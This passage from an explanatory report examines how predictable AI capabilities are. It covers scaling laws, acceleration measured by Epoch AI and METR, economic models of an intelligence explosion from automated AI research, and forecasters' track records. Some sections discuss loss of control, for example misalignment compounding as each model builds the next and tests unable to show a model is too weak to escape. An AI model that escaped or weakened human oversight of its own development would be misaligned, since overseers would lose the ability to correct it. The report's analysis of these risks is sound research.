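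Sudden learning also happens within a single training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of 50 small models saved during training, ten models at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a sequence that the model had already seen once. All 20 of the larger models learned it, but at very different points in training, and some smaller ones never did. In the run the researchers examined closely, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved version and the next.

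Baherwani and colleagues traced the leap to attention, the part of a model that determines which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. Solving the task required some parts of the network to look at the previous token and others to find what had followed it before. When the researchers copied these attention patterns into the version saved just before the leap, that version could largely do the task too.

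*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, warns that tests of a half-trained model give limited assurance about the finished one. It adds that a mechanism can develop gradually before the skill that depends on it appears. In such cases, someone who looked inside the model might be able to predict the skill. Baherwani and colleagues' results are less encouraging, because the attention patterns changed as abruptly as the answers did.

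### Predicting a skill from smaller models

Developers want to know what a large model will be able to do before they pay to train it. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that tried to predict test scores from a model's loss, or its error in predicting text. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the others, scores jumped, fell, went up and down, were too noisy to use or showed no trend. Details such as the number of answer choices could change the pattern, and measuring the loss on a different collection of text could reverse which training data looked better.

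The relationship between loss and ability is steadier when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that models trained on the same mixture of data and with the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size or design. But the curve varies widely between tasks, so a developer has to work it out for each one. Companies also change their training data from one model to the next.

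The most promising method deals directly with scores near zero. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) give small models help with each problem, for example by showing them part of a worked solution. A model that solves nothing alone may solve some problems with half the solution in front of it. Accuracy then rises smoothly with both the amount of help and the size of the model. In its simplest form, their formula is

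accuracy = σ(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃),

where *C* is the logarithm of the computing power used in training, *H* is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate the three β values from small models with varying amounts of help, then set *H* to zero and *C* to the size of the model they want to predict.

They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs to predict the score of one trained with a thousand times as much compute. In this test, a stronger model that had seen the solutions helped the small models by influencing each token they chose. The large model scored 25.9%, and the forecast was within three percentage points of that. An ordinary extrapolation from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three sets of problems, hints cut the typical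 error from 21 points to 4.3.

This weakens the claim that skills absent from small models are unpredictable. But the method requires a test with known answers, or at least a stronger model to help, and neither exists for an ability no one has thought of. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and exam questions, and only expect it to extend to agents' longer tasks.

### Gains after pre-training

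Developers can also add abilities to a model they have already pre-trained. In the running-total experiment, DeepSeek-V3 could not handle even four words at once when it had to answer directly. DeepSeek-R1, a version of the same model that writes out its reasoning first, handled more than 100. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached over 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432. A forecast based only on the computing power used in pre-training would miss such differences.

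*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), measures how much post-training can add. It uses results from about 7,000 models to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of pre-training compute. On tests of knowledge, models with only pre-training already come close to this score. On difficult mathematics and instruction following, they fall well short of it, so post-training can add much more.

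On four of six tests, the limit hardly moved from one period to the next. In mathematics it kept rising, so the same amount of pre-training compute produced more ability as developers found better methods. Zhang and colleagues compared only successive periods of a few months, and only for amounts of compute that appeared in both. The stability on those four tests therefore shows that the limits last for a while, but not that they can be extrapolated to much larger models.

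### Whether progress has sped up

Whether individual skills appear suddenly is a separate question from how fast AI improves overall. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reported that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year after that, but it warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. METR's time horizon also began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024.

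In April 2026, Epoch AI examined this more carefully with four measures: its index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a programming test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and checked how well each curve predicted later results, mainly over the next six months.

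The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate straight lines predicted them best, one for models that reason before answering and one for those that don't. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the same time, so Epoch AI cannot separate the effects. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so it is unclear from the data whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up.

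WeirdML V2 showed no break in the trend. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for. But Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a modest change.

The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. The acceleration may therefore be much weaker in the judgement and long-range planning that a loss of control would probably require. But it is strong in programming, which is also the basis of hacking.

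There is also a problem with the scale. In Epoch AI's mathematics index, a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

σ(*a*(θ − *b*)),

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. This allows a comparison of models that took different tests, but the size of a point depends on the assumed curve. A rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same gain in ability as one from 150 to 160. The ranking of models is safer than any statement about how fast they are improving.

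The latest result is higher than the trend predicted. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra. A year earlier the best score was 154, for Gemini 3 Pro, so the top score rose by about 20 points in a year instead of the 15 the trend predicted. The uncertainty range for Gemini's score alone is about seven points wide, and Bogaart and colleagues call the new record just one data point. The record may be an early sign that AI is speeding up its own development, or Claude Fable 5.2 may simply be a good model.

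### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

People who call AI progress unpredictable may mean that it jumps suddenly, that its pace changes, or that AI gains a skill nobody foresaw. Any of these can happen without the others.

A discontinuity is a leap from no ability to reliable ability after a small increase in a model's size or training. Small models have made such leaps in some skills, although many reported cases result from strict scoring. Developers can prepare by testing more often during training and giving credit for partial success. A leap may still occur, but it is less likely to happen entirely between two tests.

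If progress speeds up, abilities can arrive earlier than expected even when progress is smooth. A forecaster who extended the index's old trend from April 2024 would have expected a rise of about 20 points by November 2026, while the newer rate would have produced a rise of nearly 40. The forecaster could have predicted every ability correctly but expected them too late, which would still leave safeguards unfinished when the abilities arrived.

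An unforeseen skill is one that nobody thought to look for, though it may develop slowly and steadily in full view. OpenAI would not have foreseen its agents' message board even with better curves, because no one had a test of how well a thousand agents work together. This is probably the most dangerous of the three for control, since people can't build a safeguard against an ability they haven't imagined.

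## Whether AI that does AI research could make progress run away

Claude Fable 5.2 may have achieved its record score because AI has begun to speed up its own development. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems would design and build more capable successors, which would then do the same. Some people fear this would set off an intelligence explosion, a self-reinforcing and accelerating rise in AI capability.

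*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes AI research as choosing ideas, designing experiments to test them, running the experiments and analysing the results. At the leading companies, AI systems now write most of the code for this work, while people still choose most of the problems. Anthropic says that no system can yet design and develop its own successor unaided. It says this is not inevitable, but could happen sooner than most institutions are ready for.

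Recursive self-improvement matters for control because it would give AI systems great autonomy over the process that makes them more capable. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers who stop doing the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors, while the amount of work to check grows. AI tools could also make checking easier, so oversight could get better or worse. Anthropic describes a bad outcome in which the rare misalignment of today's models compounds as each model builds the next, until people lose control.

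### From Good's argument to Bostrom's fraction

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that designs machines better than people can would build an even better designer, and so on. This argument shows that improvement would continue, but not that it would speed up. If the first improvement takes one year, the second two and the third four, progress slows down even though each machine is a better designer than the last.

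Bostrom's *Superintelligence* deals with this gap by treating the speed of improvement as a fraction:

speed of improvement = effort applied / difficulty of the next gain.

If research effort doubles but the next gain in capability is three times as hard as the last, progress slows by a third. If the next gain is only one and a half times as hard, progress speeds up by a third. While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire staff and buy chips. Once AI does most of the research, each gain in capability also adds to the effort, and progress speeds up only if effort grows faster than difficulty.

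Bostrom thought it plausible that AI could go from human level to superintelligence within days or weeks. He described the speed of improvement as effort divided by difficulty, but neither has a unit, so this fraction can't be used to test that view. To get numerical estimates, researchers have used economists' models of growth.

### When the loop speeds up

Davidson and Houlden (2025) use such a model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They assume that AI does all the research and that the stock of chips stays the same, so all progress comes from better software, which includes algorithms and training data. They count software quality as doubling when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI system, or when the system improves enough to help research as much as doubling the number of copies would.

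Let *S* be software quality and *E* all the research effort that anyone has ever put into it. Suppose that *S* doubles *r* times whenever *E* doubles. With suitable units,

*S* = *E*^*r*.

If AI does all the research, twice the software quality means twice as much research per day, so *E* grows at the rate *S*. The growth rate of software quality is then

*g* = *r* × *S* / *E* = *r* × *S*^(1 − 1/*r*),

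where the last step uses *E* = *S*^(1/*r*). So each doubling of *S* multiplies the growth rate by

2^(1 − 1/*r*).

When *r* is 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, and there are twice as many AI researchers to do it, so the pace stays the same. Progress slows down if *r* is below 1, because the work grows faster than the workforce, and speeds up if *r* is above 1. The table shows the effect if the first doubling takes one month.

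| *r* | Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by | Second doubling takes | First 12 doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.74 | 1.35 months | about 8 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 month | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 1.12 | 0.89 months | about 7 months |

Twelve doublings multiply software quality by about 4,000. With *r* = 1.2, the formula reaches infinity after a little over nine months, so it must stop being true before then. Davidson and Houlden therefore assume that software has a best possible level and that *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches it, so even a real explosion would eventually slow to a stop.

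The simple model exaggerates the difference between the rows because it treats a doubling of the AI workforce as a doubling of useful research. In practice, many researchers working at once duplicate each other's work and have to share the chips they need for experiments. Under Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, these two effects multiply the exponent by 0.3. With this correction, the first 12 doublings take about 10 months when *r* is 1.2 and just over 20 months when it is 0.7, so progress is slower at the lower value but far from a standstill.

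### What r might be

Nobody can measure *r* for AI that does all its own research, since no such AI exists. Davidson and Houlden instead estimate *r* from past research done by people, then adjust that estimate five times.

| Consideration | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Each time the number of computer-vision researchers doubled, training efficiency doubled 1.4 times | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
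| Developers also improve models after pre-training | 4 |
| The number of chips for experiments would no longer grow | 3 |
| Researchers could no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Gains become harder to find as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The final range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance that progress would at first accelerate at about 60%.

The starting figure comes from Epoch AI's data on image recognition. A preliminary analysis suggests that the figure for language models would be somewhat higher. Several of the adjustments are educated guesses. For example, the doubling from 1.4 to 2.8 is a compromise between the factor of 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the factor of 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. Without that doubling, the calculation would end at about 0.6, and the central forecast would be a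 slowdown. The estimate is therefore good evidence that an explosion is possible, but only weak evidence that it is more likely than not.

The pace also depends on how much faster research becomes when AI first takes over. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate that software would improve 2 to 32 times as fast as it did from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. They assume that software quality has recently doubled every three months, so at eight times that pace the first doubling would take about 11 days. Even with *r* at 0.7, where each doubling takes longer than the last, the first year would bring about 15 doublings, leaving aside any limit on software. At the earlier pace, 15 doublings would have taken nearly four years.

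Simulations that combine these uncertainties give about a 60% chance of more than three years of ordinary AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. Getting from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, to ChatGPT took about three years. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers. The model assumes that nobody pauses to check what the systems are doing, though people could choose to.

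### Whether experiments run short of chips

An idea for a better algorithm is of little use until someone tests it, and testing requires computer chips. If the supply of chips is fixed, a million AI systems doing research may spend most of their time waiting for them. Chan and colleagues cite Whitfill and Wu (2025), among others, on this bottleneck and think it could dampen the acceleration.

How much it matters depends on how well clever researchers can make up for missing chips. Call research labour *L* and computing power *C*, and suppose that research output is

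*L*^0.5 × *C*^0.5.

With *C* fixed, 900 times as much labour then gives 30 times as much research, or about 15 times once Davidson and Houlden allow for duplicated work. But suppose that output is instead

2 / (1/*L* + 1/*C*).

If labour and computing power both start at 1, then 900 times as much labour only doubles the output, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2. Both formulas look reasonable. They give the same answer when labour and computing power grow together, as they have for most of AI's history, so it is hard to tell from past data which one is right.

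The main reply is that good researchers get more out of each experiment. They can run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and skip those that would teach them little. Davidson and Houlden quote interviews in which AI researchers guessed that with a tenth of the computing power they would make progress only 40% more slowly. If they are right, computing power matters less than the first formula assumes, although researchers who have never had to work with so little may misjudge how much it would slow them.

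Another version of the objection, which is harder to answer, is that the benefits of some algorithms appear only in very large training runs. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips could therefore never discover them, however many small experiments they ran. If most past progress came from such algorithms, future progress would slow sharply once the stock of chips stopped growing.

### The slowest part of the work

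In computing, Amdahl's law says that the part of a job that nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole. If AI does a share *f* of the work *k* times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

times as fast. Speeding up 90% of the work tenfold makes the whole about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did that 90% instantly, the whole would be only ten times as fast, because people would still need as long as before for the remaining tenth. Anthropic has already run into this with human code review, and its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

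The law is a good reason to doubt that automating most research will cause an explosion, but a weaker reason to doubt that automating all of it will. When the automated share rises from 90% to 99%, the limit on the speed-up rises from 10 times to 100 times, and at 100% the limit disappears. Because the largest gains come last, a company could see a moderate speed-up for years and then a huge one within months, even if AI took over tasks at a steady rate. People also move to the tasks AI still does badly, so those tasks get more attention than before.

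Many researchers expect judgement to be the last part of research that AI masters. It includes knowing which problems are worth solving, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Anthropic agrees that people are still better at this, and that nobody knows whether present training methods can close the gap. But it argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress in between, it says, comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is good at.

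This reply is persuasive for a large speed-up but not for a runaway one. If people kept only 5% of the work, and that 5% still took them as long as it does now, research could become at most 20 times as fast. For progress to run away, AI would have to take over the judgement too. In Anthropic's comparison of next research steps, Claude models improved on the moves that had led researchers astray but rarely on their good ones, which suggests that in April 2026 the models were still some way from doing so.

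### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic gives each new model the same small research problem. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

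Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a gain in real training, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code left. Comparing the models with each other and with a person doing the same task is more informative. Within a year, Claude went from roughly human level to far beyond it on a task with a fixed goal and a score that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning works best on that kind of task, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of research.

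CORE-Bench tests whether AI systems can reproduce the results of published papers using the papers' code and data. Success rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Claude agents have also carried out an open-ended safety project from hypothesis to result, although people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

None of this shows how much faster the company as a whole improves its models. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate this from the eightfold rise in code per engineer. Under each of several standard economic models, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as the lines people wrote before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Staff surveys give higher estimates but are even less reliable. METR (2026) reviewed the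 survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it had too few respondents and that its questions were too coarse. METR's earlier research also showed that people struggle to judge how much AI speeds up their own work.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A better approach is to measure how fast the models themselves improve. METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

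METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

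The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. The lower figure fits the public record, in which scores rose 20 points in a year when the trend predicted 15, or about 1.3 times as fast. But public scores leave out the models that companies use internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace, but that the scores of internal models rule this out.

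METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Epoch AI's work on reasoning models suggests one such cause, the discovery of a better training method. This could speed up progress without any help from AI, and progress might slow again once developers had used up the gains.

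The public cannot check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that could help its competitors move faster. The redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR reports finding no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the finding that matters most for an intelligence explosion, and readers have to take it on trust. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

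METR probably did not simply adopt Anthropic's view, because the company had made a milder claim in public. In August, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

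The number two is a capability threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, a level at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. A company that reaches it has to explain why its safeguards are still good enough. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

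### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

Doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling the researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate, in which Cotra had no part. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power. If each contributes half, and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double:

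0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.

Faster software progress in turn requires ideas and experiments. If research labour and computing power count equally, as in the first formula for research output above, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so a threefold speed-up takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty and estimates four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra guesses that, after several months of this, AI now gives Anthropic's researchers about a tenfold boost. This would be as if each researcher had ten working days for every calendar day, which is worth much more than having ten times as many colleagues.

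Anthropic's staff report a boost of about 12 times. This is strikingly close to the calculated figure, but the calculation is rough and the staff figure comes from the kind of survey that METR had criticised in May. The calculation is also very sensitive to its assumptions. If labour accounted for 30% of research instead of half, a threefold speed-up of software would need about 39 times as much labour. That is hard to believe, so either labour accounts for more than 30% of research or something other than AI caused part of the acceleration.

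If Cotra's figure is roughly right, it is evidence against the strictest view of the computing bottleneck. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if a shortage of chips cancelled out most of the benefit of extra labour, Anthropic could not have doubled its pace by adding labour alone. But the shortage may still start to limit progress at three or five times the old pace. In the second formula above, output rises quickly at first and then reaches a limit, and a company whose output is still rising cannot tell where that limit is.

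Davidson considers the METR report strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, because AI turned out to be better at research, and improving faster, than Davidson had realised. He considers it only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. The report shows that a modest gain in capability can add a great deal of research labour, but it provides much less evidence about how much progress that labour can produce without more chips. It also doesn't provide a direct measurement of *r*, because Anthropic's staff and computing power were both growing during the period that METR studied. Davidson thinks that progress may or may not keep accelerating in this way, and that even without an explosion, full automation would make AI progress two to three times as fast, which would already be more than society can handle.

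### Forecasts of automated AI research

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, drew a much stronger conclusion. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. They define its arrival as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be able to do all white-collar work and outperform top experts at virtually all tasks.

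They reach 2027 in several ways. Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives the second half of 2027. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff's reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. When they ran their full model and kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

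These results are not independent confirmation of each other, because most of them use data from one company over about a year, and Lifland and colleagues name the METR report as their biggest single influence. The February date is the weakest result. Their model had treated an acceleration this large as very unlikely, and they have not settled on an explanation for the error. Keeping only the few simulations that happened to match the acceleration does not fix other errors the model may have. The straight-line forecasts are less precise but depend on fewer assumptions.

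People at the AI companies tend to give slightly later dates. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a more than 60% chance that an AI system will train its own successor from start to finish before 2029, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028. They know more than outsiders about unpublished results, but they have commercial reasons to sound confident.

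The researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are far more sceptical about an explosion. In 2025 they doubted that one driven by better software alone could make algorithms more than ten times as efficient, whereas Davidson and Houlden expect at least several tenfold gains in a row. Both views predate METR's report.

Anthropic's progress over the next year should help settle the disagreement. If chips or human judgement are the limit, AI should keep making Anthropic's researchers more productive while the pace of progress settles at perhaps two or three times the old rate. If the feedback loop is strong enough for progress to run away, each equal gain on the capabilities index should take less time than the one before, even if the supply of chips grows no faster. Much of the data that could distinguish these cases is of a kind that Anthropic redacted.

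## How well people foresee and test what the next system can do

People have been forecasting AI progress long enough to have a track record. If they can roughly predict what next year's systems will do, companies can prepare safeguards in time, even when progress is fast. Otherwise, companies have to test each new system to find out what it can do, and safety depends on how good the tests are.

### What forecasters expected in 2022 and 2025

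The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants, made up of experts in various fields and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction). Both groups underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks (standard tests), superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

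The participants expected green hydrogen and carbon capture to advance much faster than they did, so they weren't simply cautious about technology. Across the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The institute also found no link between a person's accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about existential risk, so a good record of forecasting test scores is little evidence of who is right about loss of control.

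Forecasters can learn from their mistakes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved their estimates, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

Forecasters did better in a survey about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of 421 people with what happened. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and they tended to expect fast progress.

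| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
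| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 raised the best score to 24% around the time of the survey. The least accurate benchmark forecast was the one for hacking. The median respondent also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. Five benchmarks and a few risk ratings are too few to establish a pattern, but underestimating AI's abilities in hacking and weapons is especially dangerous.

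### Extending the time horizon

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, makes a simple test of forecasting by trend. If the horizon starts at *h*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

*h* = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*).

The best public model had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025. By November 2026, 20 months later, a doubling time of seven months gives

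1 × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours,

and a doubling time of four months gives

1 × 2^(20/4) = 32 hours.

METR measured time horizons of up to 27 hours, meaning that AI could complete tasks that take people that long. A forecast made in March 2025 from the long-run trend would have been too low by a factor of nearly four, while one that assumed a doubling time of four months would have been close.

The comparison is rough because METR took the second measurement on newer and harder tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that an earlier change of tasks raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. A shift of that size could easily hide the difference between 27 and 32 hours, but it is too small to explain the difference between 7 and 27.

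The January 2026 update also shows how much forecasts depend on the choice of trend. METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days from models released since 2023, and 89 days from those released since 2024. Starting from a time horizon of one hour in March 2025, the first rate gives about 25 hours for November 2026 and the second about 115. Nobody could have known in advance which rate would hold.

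Cotra's forecasts show the same difficulty. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. In February, METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. With a month left in the year, the first forecast looks more accurate than the revised one, though the change of tasks makes it hard to be sure.

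### Forecasts that ran too fast, and one that was too slow

Some people expected faster progress than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled thinking that an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was plausible. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt found that progress had been somewhat faster than in earlier years, but without very large jumps.

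The scenario *AI 2027*, which described AI progress from 2025 through 2027 in detail, has overestimated some developments and underestimated others. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from the scenario's publisher, the AI Futures Project, found that progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace in the first year. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. AI was also speeding up AI research less than the scenario had predicted.

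Lifland and colleagues, who work on the same project, say that by November that speed-up was about five months ahead of the scenario. They infer from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had also expected a much smaller speed-up for the year, between 1.15 and 1.3 times.

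The size of this error is uncertain. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's total acceleration were only 1.3 times, in which case the model was not far wrong. Mowshowitz was less surprised than others and pointed out that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier. The error may be partly due to forecasters giving too little weight to what the company had already said.

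### Whether the trends are regular enough to plan by

A reasonable reply is that companies don't need to predict every ability, only roughly how capable their systems will be in a year, and broad trends have been fairly regular. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time of METR's horizon barely changes under different methods of analysis, and in the 2022 tournament, extending a trend did at least as well as individual judgement.

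Such a trend can give a company a useful range of dates. If the horizon is 27 hours in November 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 160 hours, about a month of human work, in August 2027. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, it will get there in May 2028. A careful company could plan its safeguards for the earlier date and lose little if the later one proved right.

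A company that uses a trend this way must still notice when the rate changes. *METR time horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months still means tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

A regular trend on tests may also poorly predict performance on real work. Naam finds that the length of the tasks OpenAI's agents completed inside the company grew much more slowly between June and October than extending METR's chart would suggest. If so, a plan based on the chart would prepare for new capabilities too early, which is safer than preparing too late.

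A company can use the trend to decide when it needs stronger safeguards, but not what to prepare for, such as a model that is unusually good at hacking or at helping to make weapons. The 2025 respondents' forecasts were almost exactly right for machine-learning research but 20 points too low for hacking. To find out how good a model is at a particular task, a company has to test the model itself.

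### When the tests become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of its solvable questions. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% three years later. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scoring higher is nearly impossible, and a better model now gets much the same score as a worse one.

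METR's test saturates in a different way. When a model solves most of the hardest tasks, METR can't tell how much harder a task it could manage, and the estimate becomes very unstable. A METR researcher told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the result for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. A saturated test still gives a lower limit on what a model can do, but not the upper limit a company needs to argue that its model is too weak to escape.

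Harder tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks* considers 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. If two people attempt each task to establish how long it takes, they need

2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours

of specialist work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars. AI companies can afford that. Finding the people is harder, since Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would give several weeks to one test task. There is also little time, because a model line with a 27-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months will pass 32 hours in about four weeks.

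### Scores that are too low or too high

Testers can also miss some of what a model can do. To use a computer, a model needs software that passes it information and carries out its commands, and its performance can depend on which software it uses. METR tested five models on the same tasks with two such programs. GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes with one and 6 minutes with the other, while three of the five models showed no clear difference. These gaps are small compared with a year of progress, but they matter when a model is close to a capability threshold. A user with more time or better tools may get more out of the model than the testers did.

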